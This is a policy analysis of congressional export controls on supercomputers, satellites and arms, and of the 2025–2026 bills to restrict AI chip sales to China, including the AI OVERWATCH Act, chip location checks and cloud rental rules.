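Congress had expected the required reports to restrain the president. In the two that Clinton sent in 2000, he ignored clusters, discussed only selected military uses and left out how those uses would affect American security. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) found similar gaps in President George W. Bush's report on the 2002 increase, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported such gaps again. They did not delay any increase, because the law required a report and a waiting period but no vote.

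From February 2001 the notice procedure also had little effect, because the notice level and the ordinary license level were now the same and any computer that required a notice already needed a license. Clinton had recommended in January 2001 that the next administration ask for repeal. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to repeal the provisions. By then the provisions placed little burden on computer makers, and most members saw no reason to give up the reports.

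The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops. MTOPS counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very fast for video and sound, so it could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. The new formula multiplies the rate of calculations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialized design common in supercomputers, or by 0.3 for others. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed a machine without vector processors to run at up to 2.5 trillion calculations per second. Congress never amended the statute to match, so it still refers to 2,000 MTOPS.

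Since 2006, increases in the limit have followed decisions by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of some 40 countries that coordinates controls on dual-use goods. Its members agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because large business servers were approaching the old one. The commerce secretary reported the change to Congress in January 2023, waited 60 days and put the new limit into force in March. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected no change in the number of license applications (*Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). The 1997 provisions survived the repeal of the old export act in 2018, and as of July 2026 exporters still had to file reports on computers above the limit (eCFR, *High performance computers*).

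### Satellites on the munitions list

The satellite law grew out of the Tiananmen waivers, which American satellite makers used to launch on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after liftoff. Insurers wanted an explanation before covering another launch. Loral engineers led a review of the failure and sent their findings to Chinese officials without a State Department license. Hughes, another satellite maker, had discussed a 1995 rocket failure with the Chinese with approval only from Commerce. Advice on making a space rocket more reliable can also help a country improve its ballistic missiles.

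Two of Clinton's decisions made the affair worse for him. In 1996 he had moved licensing of the remaining commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In February 1998 he approved another Loral launch in China while the Justice Department was investigating the company, whose chairman was a major donor to the Democratic Party. When newspapers reported this in April, Republicans accused him of trading security for money. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up an investigating committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. As McLoughlin and Fergusson note, the committee also looked into computer exports, but it came too late to influence the 1997 computer law.

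Congress acted before the committee reported its findings. The defense bill for fiscal 1999 moved all commercial satellites and related parts to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 15, 1999. Clinton signed it in October 1998 while objecting to the transfer. The bill also required American monitors at many foreign launches. For a launch in China, the president had to certify that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles.

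According to the Congressional Research Service, items on the munitions list need a license for nearly every country, whoever the buyer is, with a limited exemption for Canada. A British television company that wanted an American satellite now had to go through the same system as a government buying weapons. The government soon stopped granting licenses for launches in China. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

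European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and Alcatel, later Thales Alenia Space, marketed satellites with no American parts so that customers could launch them from China. The Aerospace Industries Association, the American manufacturers' trade group, estimated the rules had cost its members $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. Supporters of repeal said the American share of the market had fallen from 73 percent to 25 percent in about a decade.

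It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Counts that used other years, or revenue instead of orders, showed smaller falls. Orders for communications satellites slumped everywhere after the telecommunications bubble burst in 2000, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government backing. The trade group also had an interest in a high figure. It is clearer that the law contributed to the fall, because a foreign company had designed a product specifically to avoid the American rules and found buyers for it.

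For years only Congress could take satellites off the list. In 2009 it asked the Defense and State departments to study the risk of doing so, and they reported in April 2012 that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. The defense bill for fiscal 2013, signed in January 2013, gave the president back the power to decide how satellites are controlled, and new rules took effect in November 2014. But Congress kept a ban on exporting satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, including for launch there. The president can waive the ban case by case after notifying Congress.

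### Shocks, bills and escape clauses

Each law followed a shock that voters could easily understand: quieter Soviet submarines, televised killings, American computers in a nuclear weapons laboratory, and help for Chinese rockets. Clinton had recently loosened the controls on computers and satellites before Congress passed those two laws, so members could blame his decisions and propose to undo them. The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China gave members a similar opportunity.

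Congress also put export provisions in bills that the president wanted to sign. By contrast, Bush could veto the export bill of 1990 without losing anything else he needed. Clinton disliked the computer and satellite provisions, but a veto would have meant rejecting the year's defense policy too. The trade act of 1988 and the State Department bill gave their sanctions weaker protection from a veto. Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade act and Bush vetoed the first version of the State Department bill, both over something other than the sanctions.

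Three of the laws covered only a few companies or products, which kept the number of opponents small. The Tiananmen law was broader and arose from repression, while the others arose from leaks of technology. Even a shock, a defense bill and a narrow target do not guarantee success. In 2018 senators had all three when they tried to punish the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, but they lost the provision in negotiations with the House.

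The laws differed most in whether the president could relax them. He could waive the satellite part of the Tiananmen sanctions, and did so about once a year. He could raise the computer limit after a waiting period, and every increase he reported took effect. But he could not move satellites off the munitions list, and they stayed there even after his departments concluded that most did not belong on it.

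### What this means for a fixed limit on AI chips

The computer case is good evidence that a performance limit goes out of date quickly when ordinary customers buy the same technology. This has already begun with AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 line in the current rules. BIS replaced part of its 2022 test after a year, and a statute would have been harder to correct.

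The computer limit failed because buyers could get the same power elsewhere or assemble it from uncontrolled parts. A fixed limit on AI chips would fail in the same way once Chinese companies could make or buy comparable chips in large numbers without American permission. That wouldn't necessarily happen at the same speed, and we can't predict when it will happen from the history of the 1990s.

Clusters are a more serious problem for export limits on AI chips than they were for limits on supercomputers. Large AI models are normally trained on thousands of linked chips, and the software that Los Alamos officials said was lacking in 2000 is now standard. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. A limit on each chip's performance therefore makes computing power more expensive without capping the total a buyer can assemble.

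The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. In 2006 BIS stopped counting calculations on short numbers because including them exaggerated a computer's usefulness for science. AI chips mostly calculate with short numbers, so TPP counts those calculations again. If Congress had written the 2006 formula into law, it would have been a poor measure of AI chips 16 years later.

Whether obsolescence is a fault also depends on what the limit is for. The computer limit was meant to keep machines out of weapons laboratories, and it no longer served that purpose once the laboratories could get them anyway. Some supporters of chip controls want to keep China a certain distance behind the best American technology. A fixed limit has an advantage for them because it becomes stricter as chips improve. A TPP of 4,800 is 30 percent of an H200's and 13 percent of a B200's. But American sellers lose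 a growing part of their product range in China, and the satellite case suggests that foreign competitors would try to replace them.

Congress can avoid locking a limit into law by letting the president adjust it, as it did in 1997. But the required report and waiting period did little to restrain the adjustments. Presidents raised the limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, and the justifications GAO examined did not meet the law's requirements.

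## The legal forms a congressional limit can take

As the computer and satellite laws showed, a limit's legal form determines what happens when Congress does nothing. The table ranks the main forms roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Effect of a waiver or an expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | An agency sends Congress information | Exports continue | Either one ends the flow of information |
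| Certification | The president vouches that a condition holds | The export stays blocked | Either one lets the export proceed without the president's word |
| Mandate to issue a rule | An agency writes the rule | The old rules stay in force | A waiver lets the agency skip the rule; after expiry it can repeal the rule |
| Notice and waiting period | An agency tells Congress, then waits | Without notice, no export; after notice, it goes ahead when the period ends | Either one removes the wait |
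| Joint resolution of disapproval | Both chambers pass it, then the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto | The export goes ahead | A waiver can let goods leave before Congress votes; after expiry Congress loses its fast procedure |
| Statutory ban | Nobody; officials must refuse | The export stays blocked | A waiver lets the president allow exceptions; after expiry the agency decides again |

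### From reports to bans

A report informs members but doesn't stop anything, and even a request for one can fail. On September 29, 2026, senators voted 51 to 47 against taking up a resolution requesting information on Israel's human rights practices, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

A certification requirement makes the president confirm that a sale meets certain conditions before it can proceed. In 1985 Congress barred delivery of American radar planes to Saudi Arabia until President Reagan certified that the sale met commitments he had given Congress four years earlier. But the president who wants the sale also decides whether it meets the conditions.

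When Congress orders an agency to write a rule, the agency usually has some choice about what the rule covers, and it may miss the deadline. Congress can attach consequences to delay. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which contains the Blackwell ban and was approved by a House committee in January 2026, would make Commerce refuse licenses for advanced chips until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an AI strategy. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), a legal analysis by a former State Department lawyer, describes the provision.

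The best-known notice requirement is in the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons sales. For most countries, the president must notify Congress 30 days before concluding a sale of major military equipment worth $14 million or more. For NATO and five other allies, the wait is 15 days and the threshold is $25 million. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the wait, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Commerce has a similar duty for a few of the goods it licenses, including some semiautomatic firearm shipments worth $4 million or more, but not for AI chips.

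A ban with no expiry date stays in force without any further decision. A president who wants to end it needs a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to close debate. If the ban has an expiry date, its supporters have to pass a new bill to extend it, and the president can veto that bill. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach a Blackwell ban of at least 18 months to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

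If a waiver is easy to use, it can weaken a ban from the day the ban takes effect. The Arms Export Control Act bans weapons sales to governments that sponsor terrorism. The president can waive that ban only after notifying Congress and determining that the sale is essential to national security.

### Why Congress can no longer block a sale on its own

Congress once had a stronger tool. Starting in 1974, it could block a large arms sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. Many other laws contained similar "legislative vetoes", some of which a single chamber could use.

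The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his American visa, and immigration officials had decided to let him remain. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision, and the House did so. The Court ruled that the House's action was legislative and therefore required "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*. Justice Lewis Powell (1983), who agreed with the result, wrote that the breadth of the ruling gave him pause, because Congress had put the legislative veto into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s.

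The same reasoning ruled out concurrent resolutions, since the president never sees those either. In 1986 Congress amended the arms export act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. An override takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. With full attendance, the numbers are:

- **House:** two-thirds of 435 is 290, so 146 members can sustain a veto.
- **Senate:** two-thirds of 100 is 66.7, which rounds up to 67, so 34 senators can sustain a veto.

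The president needs only one of those two groups to sustain a veto. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2026, so even if every Democrat voted to override a veto by President Trump, at least 20 Republicans would have to join them.

Two disputes over arms sales to Saudi Arabia, one before the change and one after, show what Congress lost. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 for a resolution to block the sale of the radar planes, but the Senate rejected it 48 to 52, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). If three more senators had voted for it, the law as written would have stopped the sale even if Reagan objected.

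In May 1986 both chambers voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, the Senate by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the most controversial weapon, the shoulder-fired Stinger, from the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead.

Congress could lawfully reverse the procedure by requiring a joint resolution of *approval* for each sale. If Congress did nothing, the sale would not happen. This would amount to a ban, with Congress passing exceptions one at a time.

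### Fifty years of votes on arms sales

Congress has never blocked a proposed arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that members have filed 127 of them and one became law. That resolution, in 1985, led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

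The arms export act makes it easy to get a vote in the Senate. If the Foreign Relations Committee hasn't reported a resolution within ten days, a senator who supports it can move to take it from the committee. The act limits debate, so opponents cannot filibuster and a simple majority is enough. The act provides no way to force a resolution out of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

In recent times, Congress came closest to blocking arms transfers in 2019. That May, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to complete 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without the usual waiting period. Congress could still vote on them. In June the Senate, which President Trump's party controlled, passed 22 resolutions against the transfers. The House passed three of them in July. Trump vetoed all three a week later, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

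Since then, opponents have mostly lost at the first vote. In December 2020 the Senate refused to take up resolutions against selling F-35 fighters and armed drones to the United Arab Emirates. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has repeatedly forced votes on weapons sales to Israel. None of his 2024 resolutions got more than 19 votes. In April 2026 the Senate rejected a resolution against selling Israel bulldozers by 40 to 59 and one against selling it bombs by 36 to 63, with every Republican opposed, according to AP's *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026). The 40 votes were more than double Sanders's 2024 high, but 27 short of the 67 that could override a veto.

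Congress has a similar disapproval procedure for nuclear technology. The latest test came on December 8, 2026, when the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block a 30-year civilian nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Three Republicans joined the Democrats, but the agreement remained on course to take effect on December 14 (Inquisitr, *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49*, 2026). The sponsors said they would return to the issue once Democrats control Congress (Zengerle, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). By then the agreement will be in force, and Trump will still be able to veto anything they pass.

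Presidents of both parties have also used the emergency waiver. The Biden administration invoked it for Ukraine and Israel. Secretary of State Marco Rubio invoked it for Israel in February 2025 and for Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait in March 2026. He used it again that May and added Qatar, according to Legis1, a legislative news and data service.

Congress can also stop a sale by ordinary law, for example in a spending bill, at any time before delivery. This requires no fewer votes, but a president will be more reluctant to veto a bill that contains other things he wants. Congress should ideally act before the seller signs a contract, because the government may owe money for breaking one.

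### Holds by committee leaders

Most of what Congress does about arms sales happens outside these votes. Since 1976 the executive branch has confidentially told the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about large sales before giving formal notice. Under the current system, it tells them 20 to 40 days ahead. A committee's chair or senior minority member can then place a hold, which asks the administration to wait until it has answered their concerns. The State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify an arms transfer" while a hold is in place.

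No statute makes a hold binding, and after *Chadha* one probably couldn't. Administrations mostly respect holds anyway. Khawam suggests they do so because negotiating quietly spares the foreign buyer a public quarrel and gives Congress less reason to tighten the law. In February 2025, however, the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel despite a hold.

Members of Congress can also hinder a sale by objecting to how it is funded. In 2016 a motion to force a vote against selling eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan failed. But members objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own funds. Pakistan never accepted the offer, which expired in May.

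Nobody knows how many sales have been stopped by holds, because the process is confidential and a sale that an administration drops early never appears in a list of votes. The Congressional Research Service says that opposition in Congress has changed the timing and contents of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others. That seems fair. The formal record of zero blocked sales understates Congress's influence, but that influence depends on the administration wanting to avoid a fight.

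The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms sale procedure to the H200 and similar chips. Khawam doubts that informal holds would develop around it, since the administration opposes the bill's purpose. Without such holds, the procedure would mainly give Congress and the public earlier information. Had the act been in force, members would have heard about each H200 license for China before BIS approved it and could have forced a debate. They would still have needed two-thirds of both chambers to stop a license that Trump wanted to grant.

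### The dispute over writing chip controls into law

Supporters of writing the controls into law argue that the executive branch can easily change them, as it did with the H20 and H200 chips in 2025. FDD Action, which lobbies for a harder line on China, warned in its briefing *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) that controls resting on executive action alone are open to "waiver, reinterpretation, and political bargaining". The briefing came out a month before Trump flew to Beijing with the chief executives of Nvidia and other technology companies. When Trump met President Xi Jinping again in September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press him on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

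This argument supports a ban without a waiver. A disapproval procedure would hardly help, because the president who struck the deal could veto the resolution.

Opponents answer that a president can't get anything in return for a concession he has no power to make. If China offered secure supplies of rare earth minerals in exchange for better chips, for example, a ban would rule out the trade before anyone could judge its merits. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, gave the best reply at the FDD Action briefing. He argued that American negotiators are stronger when Congress "sets the floor", because the other side has no reason to keep pushing for something the negotiators cannot give.

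Both views can be right, because a ban helps the president if he wants to keep chips out of the talks and hurts him if he wants to trade them for concessions. Members who think computing power will decide the AI race doubt that any concession would be worth it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued by contrast that selling the chips is worthwhile in itself, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and denies the business to Chinese chipmakers. Anyone who accepts that argument will want no limit stronger than a reporting requirement. Those who only want to keep the option of a trade could accept a ban that the president can waive, but the ban's supporters distrust waivers, and the satellite waivers after Tiananmen give them reason to.

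Speed and technical change are better arguments against a ban. BIS can rewrite a rule in days, while Congress took years to loosen its satellite law. Khawam defends much of the AI OVERWATCH Act but criticizes its ban on the most powerful chips. He argues that a ban reflects the threat as members saw it in one year and can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. He would rather extend notice and review to those chips too, with no emergency waiver, though he concedes that this requires an administration willing to treat oversight as legitimate.

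On speed, supporters have a good argument that a statutory minimum lets BIS tighten controls overnight and makes only loosening wait for Congress. The argument is weaker on technical change, because opponents worry about a limit that nobody can loosen in time. An expiry date or a procedure for adjusting the threshold would address much of that worry. The committee's version of the bill would lock its thresholds for at least two years after the administration submitted its AI strategy, then let Commerce change them with the agreement of other agencies.

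Some opponents also object on principle. When a social media post called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on the president's authority, Sacks replied "Correct." The objection is weak as constitutional law, because the president's power over commercial exports comes mainly from statutes, and no court has struck down the arms sale procedure since Congress changed it to use a joint resolution. It is stronger as a claim that the president is better placed than Congress to make these decisions.

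The two sides also disagree about what a ban would cost American companies. In the opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged members to keep such measures out of the defense bill for the sake of the AI chip industry. FDD Action replies that customers elsewhere will buy every chip Nvidia can make. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) accept that lost Chinese sales may not reduce output while factories are at full capacity. But they point to evidence that companies invest more in research when they expect a larger market, so a long ban could still slow American chipmakers.

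Bloomfield and Gordon, both law professors, also offer an explanation for the reversals that supporters complain about. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and technology companies were reluctant to anger their largest backer. By 2024 the government's share was 19 percent, and China had become one of the chip industry's biggest markets. Controls now cost the companies so much that presidents come under pressure to relax them. The professors propose pairing stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries.

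If they are right, a ban would slow the reversals without removing the pressure that causes them, and companies would lobby Congress to repeal it or wait for it to expire. FDD Action argues that a statute would give industry the predictability it needs to invest. A permanent ban might do that, but the 18-month minimum in the December agreement is shorter than the time it takes to design a new chip.

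## What the AI chip bills would require

Five bills in the Congress of 2025 and 2026 deal with the ways a Chinese company can get computing power for AI. It can buy American AI chips, rent time on them in another country or get them from smugglers. It can also buy chips made in Chinese factories, which rely on imported machines.

| Bill | Main requirement | Place in the December 2026 defense bill |
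|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones | Left out, but a cap on exports to China has a similar aim |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Commerce refuses licenses for the most powerful chips and notifies Congress before approving others | Included |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS gains authority over the rental of controlled chips | Left out, but the text orders a license requirement for large-scale rental |
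| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips need a means of detecting diversion | Included |
| MATCH Act | Commerce restricts more chipmaking machines, including those of allied suppliers | Included in a softer form |

The negotiated defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8. It still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The South Korean daily Busan Ilbo (부산일보) described its chip provisions in detail in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). Negotiators had changed many details of the April and June drafts, including the time limits.

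### American customers first

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act in 2025. It would have required a chipmaker applying for an export license to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. Sellers would have had to fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips abroad, according to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of its version of the defense bill, but the final version left it out.

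The practical objection to a rule that puts American orders first is that AI chips are scarce. If a chipmaker always has unfilled American orders, the rule works as a ban on sales to China. Supporters of such rules don't object to that effect. FDD Action (2026), endorsing the AI OVERWATCH Act, argued that American firms should not have to "wait in line behind customers in countries of concern".

BIS took up the idea in its January 2026 rule, partly by capping a chip's exports to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American users. The December text would make that ratio law for controlled chips below the ban's threshold. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send 300,000 to China and Macau.

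A ratio is easier to check than a queue of orders, but it has two weaknesses. American customers are moving to newer chips, and once they stop buying H200s, the ceiling for China stops rising. The ratio also doesn't account for factory capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses closely related processes for the H200 and the Blackwell generation, so an H200 for China can take the place of a Blackwell chip for an American buyer. The July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have addressed this by requiring Commerce to certify that exports did not divert global chipmaking capacity, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

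### The ban and the notice to Congress

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. His six original cosponsors were all Republicans, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The Senate text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), applies to buyers from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and from any other country under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state adds. As under BIS's current rules, a buyer counts if it is located in one of these countries, or if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. It sorts data-center chips into two groups:

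- **Covered chips**, which Commerce may license. These include every chip that meets the current export thresholds. They also include any chip that fetches data from memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, or that passes a similar test for its connections to other chips.
- **Restricted chips**, which Commerce must refuse to license. These have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21. A chip that first went on the market after January 1, 2026 is restricted at much lower levels, starting with a TPP of 4,800.

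The H20 narrowly misses the current thresholds, but its memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second would make it a covered chip. The H200 would also be covered, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is restricted. The RTX 4090 graphics card falls outside the bill despite its TPP of about 5,300, because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centers.

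The rule for new chips is meant to stop companies from designing products to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. Under this rule, though, Nvidia could get a license to sell China an H200 but not a new chip with a third of the H200's TPP. Busan Ilbo's account of the December text mentions only a performance threshold, not a separate rule for new chips.

Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing a covered chip, or 60 days for notices sent in the summer, when members are often away. The notice would identify the buyer and state the quantity. Commerce would have to certify, with its reasoning, that the buyer did not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work and that the sale would not reduce America's lead in total installed computing power.

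The House bill would give Congress less than the ultimate control over these exports that Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described. In June Mast offered his version as a defense bill amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have stopped a license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. But the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, which is more than a third of that time. The amendment also didn't set up a fast-track vote like the one for arms sales, so opponents in the Senate could have prolonged debate past the deadline.

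The December text cuts the notice period to 15 days. Congress gets the same 15 days to review an arms sale to a NATO ally, and 30 days for most other countries. Busan Ilbo describes a requirement to send Congress the application and the proposed license, but no special procedure for voting against a sale.

The April and June versions would also have canceled every existing license for covered chips to China, including those for the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by November. Neither Banks's July summary nor Busan Ilbo's account of the December text mentions the cancellation.

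The December text would require Commerce to refuse every license for the most powerful chips. Commerce could change the performance threshold after 18 months, so news reports describe a Blackwell ban of at least that length. The ban would continue if Commerce left the threshold alone, but an administration that wanted to sell Blackwell chips could then raise the threshold without a vote in Congress. The April version locked the threshold for longer and then required a majority vote of an interagency committee to change it.

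The main technical objection to the ban is that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. By TPP, about 22,700 H200s match 10,000 B200s (36,000 ÷ 15,832 = 2.27). For running a finished model, where memory speed often matters more, about 16,700 H200s might be enough (8,000 ÷ 4,800 = 1.67). An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, so at full power the 22,700 H200s would use nearly 60 percent more electricity than the B200s.

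Supporters can answer that the extra cost still slows Chinese developers, and that the 50 percent cap limits how many H200s they can buy. The cap may matter more than the ban. FDD Action cites Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leads, who said the American advantage in computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude", and a gap that large depends more on how many chips China has than on how fast each one is.

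The April and June versions also let American companies that met security standards send covered chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. These companies had to keep most of their computing power in the United States, and owners from China and the other listed countries could hold no more than 10 percent of the company.

### Renting chips in another country

ECRA governs the movement of goods, software and technology. A chip rented through the cloud stays where it is, and BIS has generally treated cloud computing as a service outside the law's scope. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend ECRA to cover remote access to controlled items. It would authorize BIS to require licenses for rentals but let the bureau decide which ones need them.

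A later proposal would require less. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House's China committee, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

BIS partly worked around this gap with its November 2026 rule, which controls shipments of chips to data centers that will rent them to Chinese companies on a large scale. But because the rule applies to shipments, it does little to control chips that data centers had already installed.

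The December text would cover the rental itself. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it would make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). According to Busan Ilbo, the requirement applies when a company from China or another listed country uses advanced chips abroad above a certain scale. The text is stronger than Lawler's bill because Commerce would have to act, but narrower because it covers only large-scale use of AI chips, while Lawler's bill would let BIS control access to other items too.

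A cloud provider may not know who its customers are. A Chinese developer can rent chips through a shell company in Singapore, or split its work among several providers so that each contract stays below the size threshold. Splitting works poorly for training a large model, which usually needs thousands of chips exchanging data constantly for weeks. A provider will also notice a customer that wants that many. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each user's request can go to a different data center. A size threshold will therefore limit training more than everyday use.

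Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips without renting any through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training their own model on them. The December text gives the government 210 days to decide whether to put operators of the fake account networks used for distillation on an export control list.

### Detecting smuggled chips

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a means of checking whether someone has diverted them. Huizenga's June 2026 text, also published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), set this timetable from the day the law took effect:

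- Within 210 days, Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose.
- Within 270 days, it publishes a proposed rule.
- Within one year, it issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms on exports.
- After two years, and then annually for three more, it reviews possible improvements, which it may make compulsory.

The June text covers exports to every foreign country but lets Commerce set different requirements by region and buyer. According to Busan Ilbo, the December text also requires security mechanisms for AI data-center chips sent abroad, which could include chips that South Korean companies buy.

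Huizenga's text uses "mechanism" broadly. A mechanism can be software that reports a chip's location, a periodic inspection of the data center, or a signed statement from an American company that it can account for its chips. Commerce could therefore meet the requirement with paperwork in many cases.

Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it determined that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its ordinary export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

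Critics doubt that location checks are reliable. Huizenga's amendment mentions a type in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip can sign its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

A chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, can reply to a server in nearby Singapore within a few milliseconds. If smugglers have moved it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers from the server, the signal's round trip through fiber takes at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip in Johor look too far away, but smugglers can't make the reply from Shenzhen arrive much sooner.

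They could also extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia respond in its place, though good hardware security makes that difficult. More simply, they could disconnect the chip from the internet. The server would then get no response, but that also happens when a data center loses its connection. Near a border, the timing may not be precise enough to show which side the chip is on. And a Chinese company can still use a chip over the network while the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

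These limits make the checks better at producing leads than proof. If 2,000 chips from one reseller stop responding in the same month, investigators know which reseller to look into. That is much better than waiting for tips, but people still have to follow up.

Another worry is that a channel for checking a chip could let hackers in or let Washington switch off a customer's computers. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, location checks that need hardware changes, or anything that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity. These assurances make the chips easier to sell to allied countries, but they also mean that a smuggled chip would probably keep working after failing a check.

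### Limiting China's chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act covers the machines Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who backs the bill, says it would prevent sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The United States already restricts its own companies' sales of many of these machines, but the Dutch and Japanese governments allow some sales that the U.S. government wants to stop.

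According to Busan Ilbo, the December text names three types of machine:

- Immersion lithography machines, such as those of the Dutch company ASML, print circuit patterns on silicon with deep ultraviolet light passing through a thin layer of water. Chinese factories have used them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes.
- Advanced hybrid bonding machines join chips directly at their metal contacts.
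- Advanced thermocompression bonding machines join chips with heat and pressure. Manufacturers use them to stack the fast memory that AI chips need.

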